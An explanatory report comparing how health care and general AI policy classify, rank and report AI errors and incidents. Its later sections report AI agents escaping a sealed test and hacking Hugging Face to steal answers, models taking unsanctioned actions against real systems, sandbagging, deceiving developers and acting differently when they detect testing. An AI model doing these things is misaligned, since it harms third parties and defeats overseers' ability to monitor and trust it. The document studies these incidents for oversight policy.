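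Ren and Lee and their colleagues measured the time from authorization to recall, so a company that corrected a fault within a week of discovering it can look worse in their data than one that ignored complaints for years. The time from the first credible complaint to the recall would be a better test of a manufacturer.

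## Reporting AI errors from hospitals

Many AI errors never lead to a device report or a recall, either because nobody tells the maker or because the tool isn't a medical device. Hospital staff are often the first to see these errors, and several US organizations now ask staff to report them. Published figures are scarce so far. The largest state reporting system has found "very few" reports in which AI helped cause an event, but gives no exact number.

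### ECRI's network for AI errors

On August 25, 2026, ECRI opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors. The network has offered a free, confidential way to report problems with medical technology since 1972. ECRI now also asks for reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, even if the reporter can't prove that AI was the cause. This includes near misses. For example, if an AI scribe adds an allergy that the patient never mentioned and the doctor deletes it, the doctor can report the error, whether or not the scribe is a medical device.

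Clinicians, other health care professionals and organizations anywhere in the United States can report AI errors to ECRI. ECRI's clinicians and engineers triage and investigate each report, then tell the sender what they found. ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* explains that if they believe a specific device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage a correction. They also add the report to ECRI's databases and may publish an alert. But ECRI can't force a company to hand over the logs that would explain an error.

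The categories are broad and overlapping: errors, malfunctions, near misses, incorrect outputs and unsafe AI behavior. If an AI recommends a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, the event is an error, an incorrect output and a near miss. ECRI doesn't appear to have published a finer set of codes for AI, so outsiders can't easily compare its reports with those that use the IMDRF terms.

ECRI justified the expansion by pointing out that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient. More reports will help ECRI learn what goes wrong, but ECRI can't calculate error rates from them without knowing how often the tools are used.

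ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The unsure group may be the most important result, since it is these people's job to know about such errors. The AI tools respondents encountered most were ambient scribes (37 percent), followed by chatbots and the decision support built into patient records (31 percent each). Medical device law does not cover many scribes, so ECRI could hear about failures that the scribes' makers have no duty to report.

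### The FDA contract

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, spoke about the network on November 18 at HLTH USA, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said that AI reports had begun to arrive. He didn't say how many, and his remark seems to be the only public evidence of such reports.

Schabacker also announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He didn't give the contract's value or a timetable, or name any hospitals. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on December 3.

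*FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a US trade report, adds secondhand details. Hospitals would join an advisory group and supply 12 months of data on how the devices perform. ECRI would test some devices in its laboratory and build a public website with a performance dashboard, where regulators, makers and hospitals could look for early signs of faults or bias.

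If the plan works, data from routine use would supply the missing denominator for error rates, and ECRI could compare the same product's rates in different hospitals. But the hospitals that volunteer will probably have better data teams than most, and a year may be too short to reveal a slow decline in performance. The contract also concerns AI-enabled devices, which probably excludes most AI scribes and general chatbots.

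Monitoring and reporting both take time, and a hospital may have to act the same day. Schabacker asked who in a hospital has the authority to intervene when a tool goes wrong. Health Data Management splits this into three jobs: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding when it is safe to use again. Schabacker was also skeptical of human review that is mostly a formality. If a clinician glances at each X-ray after the AI has read it, the hospital still doesn't know how many serious errors the clinician catches.

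### Advice from the Joint Commission and CHAI

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to treat AI errors like other patient safety events. The guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits and inspects many hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which announced it on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Staff would record an error in the hospital's own incident system, and the hospital would send a version without identifying details to an independent body that can warn others. The two organizations call this "blinded" reporting.

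They advise hospitals to use existing channels where possible, such as a patient safety organization or the Joint Commission's process for the most serious events, known as sentinel events. If the AI is a regulated device, the hospital should also use the FDA's channels. CHAI was also preparing a Health AI Registry for voluntary reports.

The Joint Commission and CHAI give three examples of what to report: unsafe recommendations, a major drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs. Bias and falling performance are rarely visible in a single case, so a hospital has to monitor its tools before it can report either. The guidance therefore includes regular testing, with more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions, and an agreement with each vendor on how to share information about updates and local problems.

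All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for responsible use of AI, which 24x7 reports is also voluntary.

### How safety reports record AI

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes standard data elements, called the Common Formats, for reports to patient safety organizations. AHRQ lets users decide whether and how to include each element. A 2024 federal notice, AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program*, linked these organizations and the Common Formats to a planned national program on AI safety, but no counts of AI errors from such a program appear to be public.

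Ordinary safety reports also suit AI badly because the forms usually have no place for the model's input, output or version, as *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reporter can put these in the narrative, but few will think to do so, and the vendor may have changed the model by the time anyone asks.

Some hospitals are adding a field for AI, and Medicare now encourages clinicians to do the same. One improvement activity in its 2026 quality payment program is to create a field for "AI-attributable events", including near misses, and to document how the practice looks for causes and plans to prevent recurrences. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, the definition covers "any electronic tool that is being used to support clinical decision making". Taken literally, this includes a dose calculator that uses no machine learning. Counts from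 such a field could therefore overstate AI's role in errors, even if many real AI errors go unreported.

MedStar, a US health system, already has a way to flag AI in its reporting system. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, MedStar's Ratwani calls the flag "a weak solution" that won't catch much, because staff may attribute a problem to something other than the AI.

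### What Pennsylvania found

Pennsylvania requires hospitals, surgical centers and birthing centers to report events that harmed or could have harmed patients, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. The state's database is the largest of its kind in the country, with more than 5.8 million reports. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 new reports for 2025, of which about 13,000, or 4 percent, concerned serious events.

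For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, state researcher Taylor (2025) searched a limited sample of the reports for AI. According to a summary by the Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs the database, AI appeared mainly in tools that watch for patients leaving their beds, interpret monitor data, read images or take dictation.

In most of these reports, AI had detected a problem or helped to prevent one. Often it flagged an important imaging finding that a human reader had missed. In other cases it warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff couldn't get there before the patient fell. AI had contributed to only a few events. In some it had misread an image. In another, a new program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding.

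When AI catches a radiologist's error, its part is obvious and the reporter has a reason to mention it, but when a radiologist trusts an AI that missed a tumor, there may be no report at all. The reports therefore don't show that AI prevents more harm than it causes.

The Patient Safety Authority acknowledges that it may be missing AI events, and now asks reporters to write "AI" in the narrative and name the software. This should make the reports easier to search, but it will also make trends hard to interpret, because a jump in AI reports next year may only mean that staff followed the request. Kepner and Jones give the same warning about the database in general. The Authority's director welcomed the increase in reports in 2024 as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

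Pennsylvania hospitals filed 32 reports per 1,000 patient days in 2025. Dividing AI reports by patient days would not give an error rate for AI, because a patient day may involve a dozen AI outputs or none.

### Why staff don't report AI errors

Staff can't report errors that they don't notice. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) describes mistakes in AI-written notes as hard to detect. Nothing in the note shows that a symptom is missing, and a doctor who has seen 20 patients since the consultation may not remember the symptom. With decision support, a clinician may follow a poor recommendation and find out only much later, when the outcome is hard to connect with the advice.

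Others notice the error but don't know that AI was involved. Many AI functions are unlabeled parts of a larger product, such as a monitor or a records system. A nurse who gets no warning about a deteriorating patient might report a communication failure. Asking the nurse to write "AI" in the report won't help, but a hospital could keep a list of its AI products and where it uses them, and check incident reports against that list.

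The most common reason AI scribe errors go unreported may be that doctors correct them without telling anyone. A doctor who removes an invented allergy from a draft has done what the tool's maker expects, and may not think of it as a safety event. The correction protects that patient but doesn't warn the next doctor who gets the same error. Underreporting of device problems is older than AI, and ECRI ranked it tenth on its list of hazards for 2023. TechNation quotes a clinician who said of a known fault, "we figured out a workaround."

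Fear of blame also discourages reports. AI may increase that fear, because reporting an AI error in a signed note means admitting that someone signed the note without catching it.

One report can matter a great deal. The Patient Safety Authority gives an example that didn't involve AI. On a Sunday night, a nurse noticed that her pager had stopped receiving heart alarms. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit and found that none of their pagers worked either. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers had the alarms working again by 12:30 a.m. A nurse who suspects that an AI warning system has stopped sending alerts usually can't check it in seconds, as she could with a pager.

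A hospital can estimate how many AI errors its staff don't report. In a hypothetical example, doctors sign 20,000 AI-drafted notes in a year and report four serious errors. Reviewers compare a random 500 of the notes with recordings of the consultations and find serious errors in 10, or 2 percent. That rate suggests about 400 errors among all the notes, so staff reported roughly one in 100. Because the sample is small, the true total could be from about 200 to 700, but even the lowest figure is about 50 times the number of reports.

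### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, in which colleagues reconstruct a case that went badly and discuss what to change, without seeking to blame anyone. Mui and colleagues propose the same for AI errors. They intend their method for learning from errors a hospital already knows about, not as another reporting channel. It covers AI that staff use, including consumer chatbots the hospital never approved, but not chatbots that patients consult on their own.

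The clinician who reports a case records the tool, the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been and what harm could have followed. Investigators then try to add technical facts, such as the model version, the logs and whether the hospital had approved that use. If the logs don't exist, the review goes ahead anyway and treats their absence as a weakness to correct. A group that includes clinicians, safety staff and informatics experts then classifies the case in four steps:

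- **Trigger:** the condition that exposed the weakness
- **Mechanism:** how the AI, or the way people worked with it, produced the risk
- **Clinical pathway:** the effect on the patient's care
- **Corrective action:** the remedy that the group assigns

Mui and colleagues illustrate the method with five invented cases. In the most detailed, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees a new doctor and asks for more methotrexate. Her old records list 10 mg but not how often she takes it, and the label on her bottle reads "daily". Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, so taking it daily would give her seven times the intended dose. That could damage her liver, stop her from making enough blood cells, or kill her.

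The doctor asks an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recommends a refill of 10 mg daily with routine monitoring. Its instructions had told it to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on, but it didn't mention the missing schedule. The reviewers classify the case like this:

| Step | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The old records were incomplete and the bottle had a daily dose on it |
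| Mechanism | The model deferred to the wrong label and missed a well-known danger of this drug |
| Clinical pathway | It recommended an unsafe prescription, which could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | A fixed software check on how often patients take methotrexate; verification of the patient's medicines; a warning when outside records are incomplete; pharmacist review of risky refills; monitoring of similar refills |

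Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps the group choose a remedy. Better records would have removed the trigger here, but they wouldn't have helped in the other four cases, where the prompt contained the key fact. For example, the model recommended an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with warfarin, although the prompt stated that the patient took warfarin. For a child with an ear infection, it suggested "standard dosing" without using the weight in the prompt. A fixed check would work in both kinds of case, and the hospital could install one without knowing why the model failed. But such checks only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, and pharmacists have limited time for extra reviews.

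The evidence for the method is thin. Two reviewers classified all five cases and agreed on every step, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. The cases were also tidy vignettes, which are much easier to classify than a real event with missing logs and conflicting memories. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method in practice and that hospitals will tend to review the cases in which staff recognized the AI's role.

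The four steps don't include a grade for severity or frequency. A hospital with 50 reviewed cases and the money to fix five would need something like England's risk matrix to choose among them. But Mui and colleagues require each review to end with a deadline, a follow-up plan and a named person responsible for the remedy, which should make it harder for a hospital to discuss a case and then do nothing.

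### Voluntary or mandatory reports

If a hospital holds these reviews within its formal patient safety system, federal law may protect the records. The usual argument for confidential reporting is that people are more honest when a plaintiff's lawyer can't read what they write. This argument is especially strong for near misses, because a doctor who caught an error before it harmed anyone has little to gain from making it public.

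Joint Commission and CHAI add that voluntary reporting avoids a "stifling regulatory burden" that could hold back useful AI. The American Hospital Association takes a similar position on monitoring. It wants the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of resources, 24x7 reports. The concern about burden is reasonable for a small hospital with no data team, but it's a weaker argument against reporting than against monitoring. Pennsylvania's facilities already file more than 300,000 reports a year, and one more question about AI would add little work. CHAI's members include technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

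Voluntary reporting also has drawbacks. Hospitals can benefit from others' warnings without reporting anything themselves, and those that report the most may look the most dangerous if their names become public. If reports stay confidential, a hospital about to buy an AI scribe may never learn that other hospitals had trouble with it.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the free riding but wouldn't make staff notice more errors. Pennsylvania has required reporting for years and still found very few events caused by AI. The device reports that manufacturers must send to the FDA are public, but many arrive late or lack basic facts. Making these reports public may even encourage companies to write as little as the rules allow.

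Requiring hospitals to report errors is a separate choice from making the reports public. Pennsylvania requires reports but publishes mostly totals and lessons. A sensible rule for AI might require hospitals to report serious harm, with the product and version made public but not the hospital's name. Reporting near misses could stay voluntary and confidential, since a legal duty to report every corrected AI draft would be impossible to enforce.

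Such a rule would need a clear test for AI's involvement. If hospitals had to report only harm that AI had caused, they could leave out most cases, because the cause is seldom certain at first. A better test would require a report whenever staff had relied on an AI output in the care that led to the harm, and let investigators work out whether the output caused it.

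## What the schemes put first, and what they offer AI safety at large

Suppose three things go wrong in one week. At a hospital, imaging software fails to flag a pneumonia, so doctors treat the patient late and she needs intensive care. At a clinic, an AI scribe sold as a paperwork aid adds warfarin to the record of a woman who has never taken it. Her doctor signs the note, and a colleague later withholds a painkiller she needs because it interacts with warfarin. At home, a man asks a general chatbot about chest pressure. The chatbot suggests heartburn, he goes to bed, and a heart attack does lasting damage.

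### Three events in seven schemes

The table shows what each scheme would record, and at what rank if it has ranks.

| Scheme | Missed pneumonia | Invented medicine | Chatbot advice at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes before sale | IMDRF category III if the condition is critical, II if serious; US Class II | No class, because a plain scribe isn't a device | No class; IMDRF category III if the maker sold it for triage |
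| ECRI's 2026 lists | No entry of its own among the hazards; first among the patient safety concerns, as trust in diagnostic AI | No entry of its own | First among the hazards |
| NHS risk matrix | Usually outside the standards, as standalone device software | Incorrect information, major severity; score of 2 to 5 depending on likelihood | Outside the standards |
| IMDRF codes | False negative result; no rank | At best "incorrect result", if the scribe counts as a device; no rank | The same general code would fit, but nobody has to file a report |
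| FDA reports | Serious injury, if the maker learns of it; no rank | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Recalls | Class I or II, if the maker finds a fault and corrects it | None; perhaps a routine update | None; perhaps a routine update |
| Hospital channels | Incorrect output; no rank | Incorrect output, or a near miss if someone catches it; no rank | Only if a clinician hears of it and reports it |

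The missed pneumonia produces the most records. A regulator has classified the product, a coder can name the failure, and the maker may have to report it and later recall the software. Most of those records include no rank, though. The chatbot's advice falls under ECRI's top hazard, but there is almost no record of it elsewhere because nobody involved has a duty to make one.

The ranks also measure different things, so they can't be merged into one. A risk class reflects how much harm a type of product could do. An NHS score is an estimate for one hazard in one setting, and a recall class grades a fault that someone has already found. A place on ECRI's list reflects how much attention ECRI thinks a subject deserves this year. The invented medicine could therefore score 4 at one clinic and appear on no national list without either result being a mistake.

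### Agreement about use, disagreement about what counts

The schemes come closest to agreeing on how much depends on the people who use and check the software. ECRI ranked misuse first among its hazards. According to its summary, ECRI's staff look at a technology together with the tasks, organization and physical space around it. In the NHS example of AI-written notes, halving the share of errors that the doctor misses helps just as much as halving the tool's errors.

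Recalls and FDA reports are weak evidence that use matters less than faults in software or hardware. Most of them concern such faults, but manufacturers produce nearly all of these records, and they can't issue a recall for the way people use a scanner.

Only ECRI gives weight to publicity. ECRI also requires a hazard to be preventable before it can go on the list, whereas the NHS scores the risk first and then asks what can be done about it. A grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce would therefore be missing from ECRI's list, but it would stay in an NHS hazard log with a score of 4 or 5, which makes it unacceptable.

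A product's intended use determines whether it gets a risk class and whether its maker must report its failures, but it plays little part in ECRI's ranking or the hospital channels. The schemes also differ in what must happen before they apply. FDA reports and hospital channels require an event. A recall requires a known fault but no injury, while risk classes, NHS scores and ECRI's list require neither a known fault nor an injury.

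### The OECD's form for AI incidents

General AI safety has no equivalent of the FDA, but several bodies have begun setting up ways to record incidents. The broadest comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy standards. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) gathered 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including a portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the sender, the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system relates to the event.

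Severity runs from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster". The OECD uses "hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so it covers near misses as well as the possible sources of harm that the word refers to in ISO 14971.

All three health care events would fit the form. The missed pneumonia is a "failure to act", because people relied on the software to detect it and it didn't. The chatbot's advice is a direct cause or a contributing factor. The invented medicine is harder to place. Perset and colleagues give a similar example, in which a diagnosis tool suggests a wrong treatment and a physician accepts it. They classify this as overreliance, which they treat as an indirect link. The label draws attention to the physician even though the tool was wrong. A reporter may select several links and could add "direct cause", but people tend to follow examples.

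The overreliance category also includes deliberate misuse, such as secret surveillance with a facial recognition system. A doctor's excessive trust in software and an official's use of it to spy require entirely different remedies, so a policymaker would learn little from the number of cases in this category.

A more serious weakness is that the name and version of the AI system are optional. Without them, nobody can tell whether 50 reports concern 50 models or one. The breadth of deployment is also optional and has only four levels, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. At the time of the paper, the OECD's incident monitor also drew its cases from the news, so the database left out incidents that got no news coverage.

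### Incident duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models and sets a much higher bar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this leads to death or injury.
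- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The state's form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. None of the three health care events would qualify, even if the man had died because of the chatbot's advice.

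An incident in July 2026 showed how high the threshold for reporting is. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in a sealed environment. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, around 700 agents took part. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

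Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, and that New York and Illinois use the same definition. The deception category requires a developer to establish that a model was deceptive and that the event shows increased catastrophic risk. They argue that it makes little sense to require developers to establish these things first, because an incident report should help people find them out.

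California may change this. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, make independent testing compulsory and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Health care has a good deal of experience deciding how to triage such information.

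The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar, counting one person's death or serious harm to their health as a serious incident. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report such incidents, and the European Commission published a form for this in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. If the man's chatbot ran on one of these models, the model's maker might have to report his heart attack if it learned of it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

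act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that the FDA also applies. The law firm relays the Commission's warning that evidence of what led to an incident is easily overwritten or lost, so companies should keep records before anything goes wrong. Hospitals that review AI errors without logs have the same problem.

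### Developers' risk reports and outside review

Unlike incident rules, which cover past events, developers' risk reports try to judge dangers in advance. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three subjects in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026): misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's report concentrates on catastrophes, so bad advice about chest pain is outside its scope.

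The part on misalignment works much like an NHS safety case. It rests on eight numbered claims, each with its own supporting argument. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

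METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In safety-case terms, they accepted the score but not most of the controls meant to justify it. That should worry anyone who expects the models to improve, because the reassurance depends mainly on limits to the models' abilities, which are changing fastest.

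The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and gave the company the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

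A notified body in Europe can keep a medical device off the market by refusing a certificate, whereas an AI developer can carry on after METR publishes its disagreement. Outside reviewers also still need the developer's invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in earlier in 2026, but no rule required companies to participate.

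### What general AI safety could borrow

ECRI's question about insidiousness is probably the easiest for AI safety to borrow. Anthropic's report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. If a model did this to safety research, no single piece of work would look like an incident, and a ranking based on incident reports would put the problem last. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming, but the company detected it and it became public within weeks. A ranking that accounted for how long a failure could go unnoticed would place sandbagging higher, even though it has drawn no comparable news coverage.

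**Preventability** needs more care as a criterion. It is a sensible requirement for a hospital deciding what to fix this year, but it could be harmful for people who fund research, because nobody yet knows how to reduce some of the most important problems. The NHS scores the risk first and then considers what anyone can do about it, which works better here. A high score with no remedy then becomes a reason to look for one or to hold back the product.

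The FDA's malfunction rule offers a template for near-miss reports, because it covers faults that hurt nobody but would likely kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. A company can usually judge that risk without first proving what its model was "trying" to do. To cover the Hugging Face attack, the rule would need a broader definition of harm, since a second break-in at a software platform might injure nobody. Adding serious damage to computer systems that other people depend on would probably be enough.

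Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields or failed safeguards. Their test would catch more, but companies could disagree about what counts as unexpected. Their proposed timing is more clearly an improvement. Companies would send a short notice while still containing the problem and a full account afterwards. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, because nobody can know in advance every detail a form should cover.

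Under near-miss rules, a state office with a few specialists could soon have more AI reports than it can read. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal among seven dimensions of a reporting system, and the goal seems the right place to start. An office that aims to learn from reports can accept them confidentially and read a sample of the minor ones, but one that aims to hold companies to account has to follow up each case and name the company.

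Shared codes would make that reading easier, and software can now do much of the coding. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which language models sorted incidents by severity, subject, cause and other features. On three of five coding schemes, several models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. They did much worse at assigning the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. After the researchers refined the models' instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the level of agreement between people on all five schemes, though only on the pilot sample. But consistent coding can't supply facts that a report leaves out, so the OECD would gain more from requiring reports to give the AI model's name and version than from adding any new category.

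The IMDRF codes also record cause and effect separately, so a reporter can describe what people saw and add the cause later. California's deception category combines the model's conduct, the reason for it and its implications for future risk in a single test. With separate fields, OpenAI could have stated in its first report that agents left a closed test and entered another company's servers, and marked the cause as unknown.

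AI developers can count usage more easily than hospitals can, because their systems can log every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs (21 percent) conducted by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hardly any device reports include such a rate.

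A useful failure rate divides the failures by the occasions on which that failure was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which the company's models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access. It found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The second covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed the same four. The first search gives a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs, and the second gives one in 120 million. The second rate sounds far more reassuring, mostly because Anthropic had added an enormous number of runs with little opportunity for a break-in.

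### What a copy of the health care schemes would miss

Health care's methods work best on harms that are frequent, separate and accidental, and rare catastrophes are none of these. If some use of AI had a one percent chance each year of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Severity scales built for hospitals also have too few levels for catastrophes. In the NHS matrix, an accident that killed five million people would be in the same row as one that killed five. An AI safety body would need more rows at the top, and a rule for comparing catastrophes with everyday harm.

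**Using one model in many places** can turn many small risks into one large one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different product with a one percent chance per year of a serious fault. About ten hospitals a year would have a fault, and the rest could learn from them and take their patients. If all 1,000 used the same model, with the same chance of a fault, none would have one in about 99 years out of 100, and all would have it at once in the other year. Both cases average ten failures a year, but the shared model would look safer in most years. ECRI's breadth criterion allows for such failures, but event reports treat each one as separate. Counting the four break-ins that Anthropic found as independent failures would miss that they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

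Medical regulators generally assume that a product works the same way in a test as in a clinic, apart from differences between patients. **Models that behave differently when tested** break that assumption. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that when it replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have attacked less partly because they noticed the test. Rerunning the same benchmarks after launch, as the FDA suggests for generative devices, wouldn't show which explanation is right.

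The FDA's idea of shadow deployment might help a little, because software working on live cases has fewer clues that it is being tested. It suits a program that reads scans, but it suits an agent less well because an agent's actions have to take effect before it can continue with the task, and the test then has real consequences.

**Deliberate misuse** can make rare failures likely. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user who asks one question will almost never see it fail. But if each attempt is independent, someone who makes 10,000 different attempts has about a 63 percent chance of success, and someone who makes 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. Health care does face attackers, and old devices that are open to cyberattack are eighth on ECRI's 2026 list. But the "misuse" at the top of that list is mostly innocent, and reporting systems depend on users who want the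 problem solved. An attacker who finds a weakness has good reason to hide it. Publishing a detailed report can also help the next attacker, so warnings about pathogens may need to be less open than warnings about feeding tubes.

### Can a hazard list name harms before they happen?

A defender of health care's approach could reply that much of this criticism applies only to schemes that count events. Neither ISO 14971 nor ECRI's list requires a hazard to have already caused a catastrophe, and either could include loss of control or a shared model failing everywhere it is used.

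ECRI's record supports part of this. It ranked chatbots first without any count of injuries, and it warned about biased imaging software in its 2021 list, when far fewer AI devices were on sale. But ECRI states that its topics often come from users' reports of events and near misses. Chatbots reached first place more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when tens of millions of people a day were already asking it about their health. The ranking came before injury statistics but well after the technology was in wide use. That can be early enough for a hazard that injures people one at a time, but it would be too late for one whose first serious failure is irreversible.

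The opening of SB 53, a general AI safety law, names AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced models. Ten months after the law passed, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Lawmakers had named the right hazard, but the law's reporting rule didn't apply when it appeared in a milder form. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that people had often dismissed earlier warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

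This suggests that a list of possible harms is of little use unless it also specifies which early sign would raise a hazard's priority and who must then act. An NHS hazard log comes close to this, because someone must reduce any risk scored 4 or 5. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research has a similar purpose. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, so whoever sets a threshold probably shouldn't be the only one to decide when a model has reached it.

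People may also overrate foresight because they remember the warning about escaped agents, which came true, and forget warnings that didn't. ECRI doesn't appear to have checked how many of its listed hazards later caused serious harm, or how many serious harms it never listed. Someone could check both by comparing its old lists with later injury records. AI developers' risk reports are too recent for such a check, but developers could make one possible by attaching probabilities and dates to their claims now.
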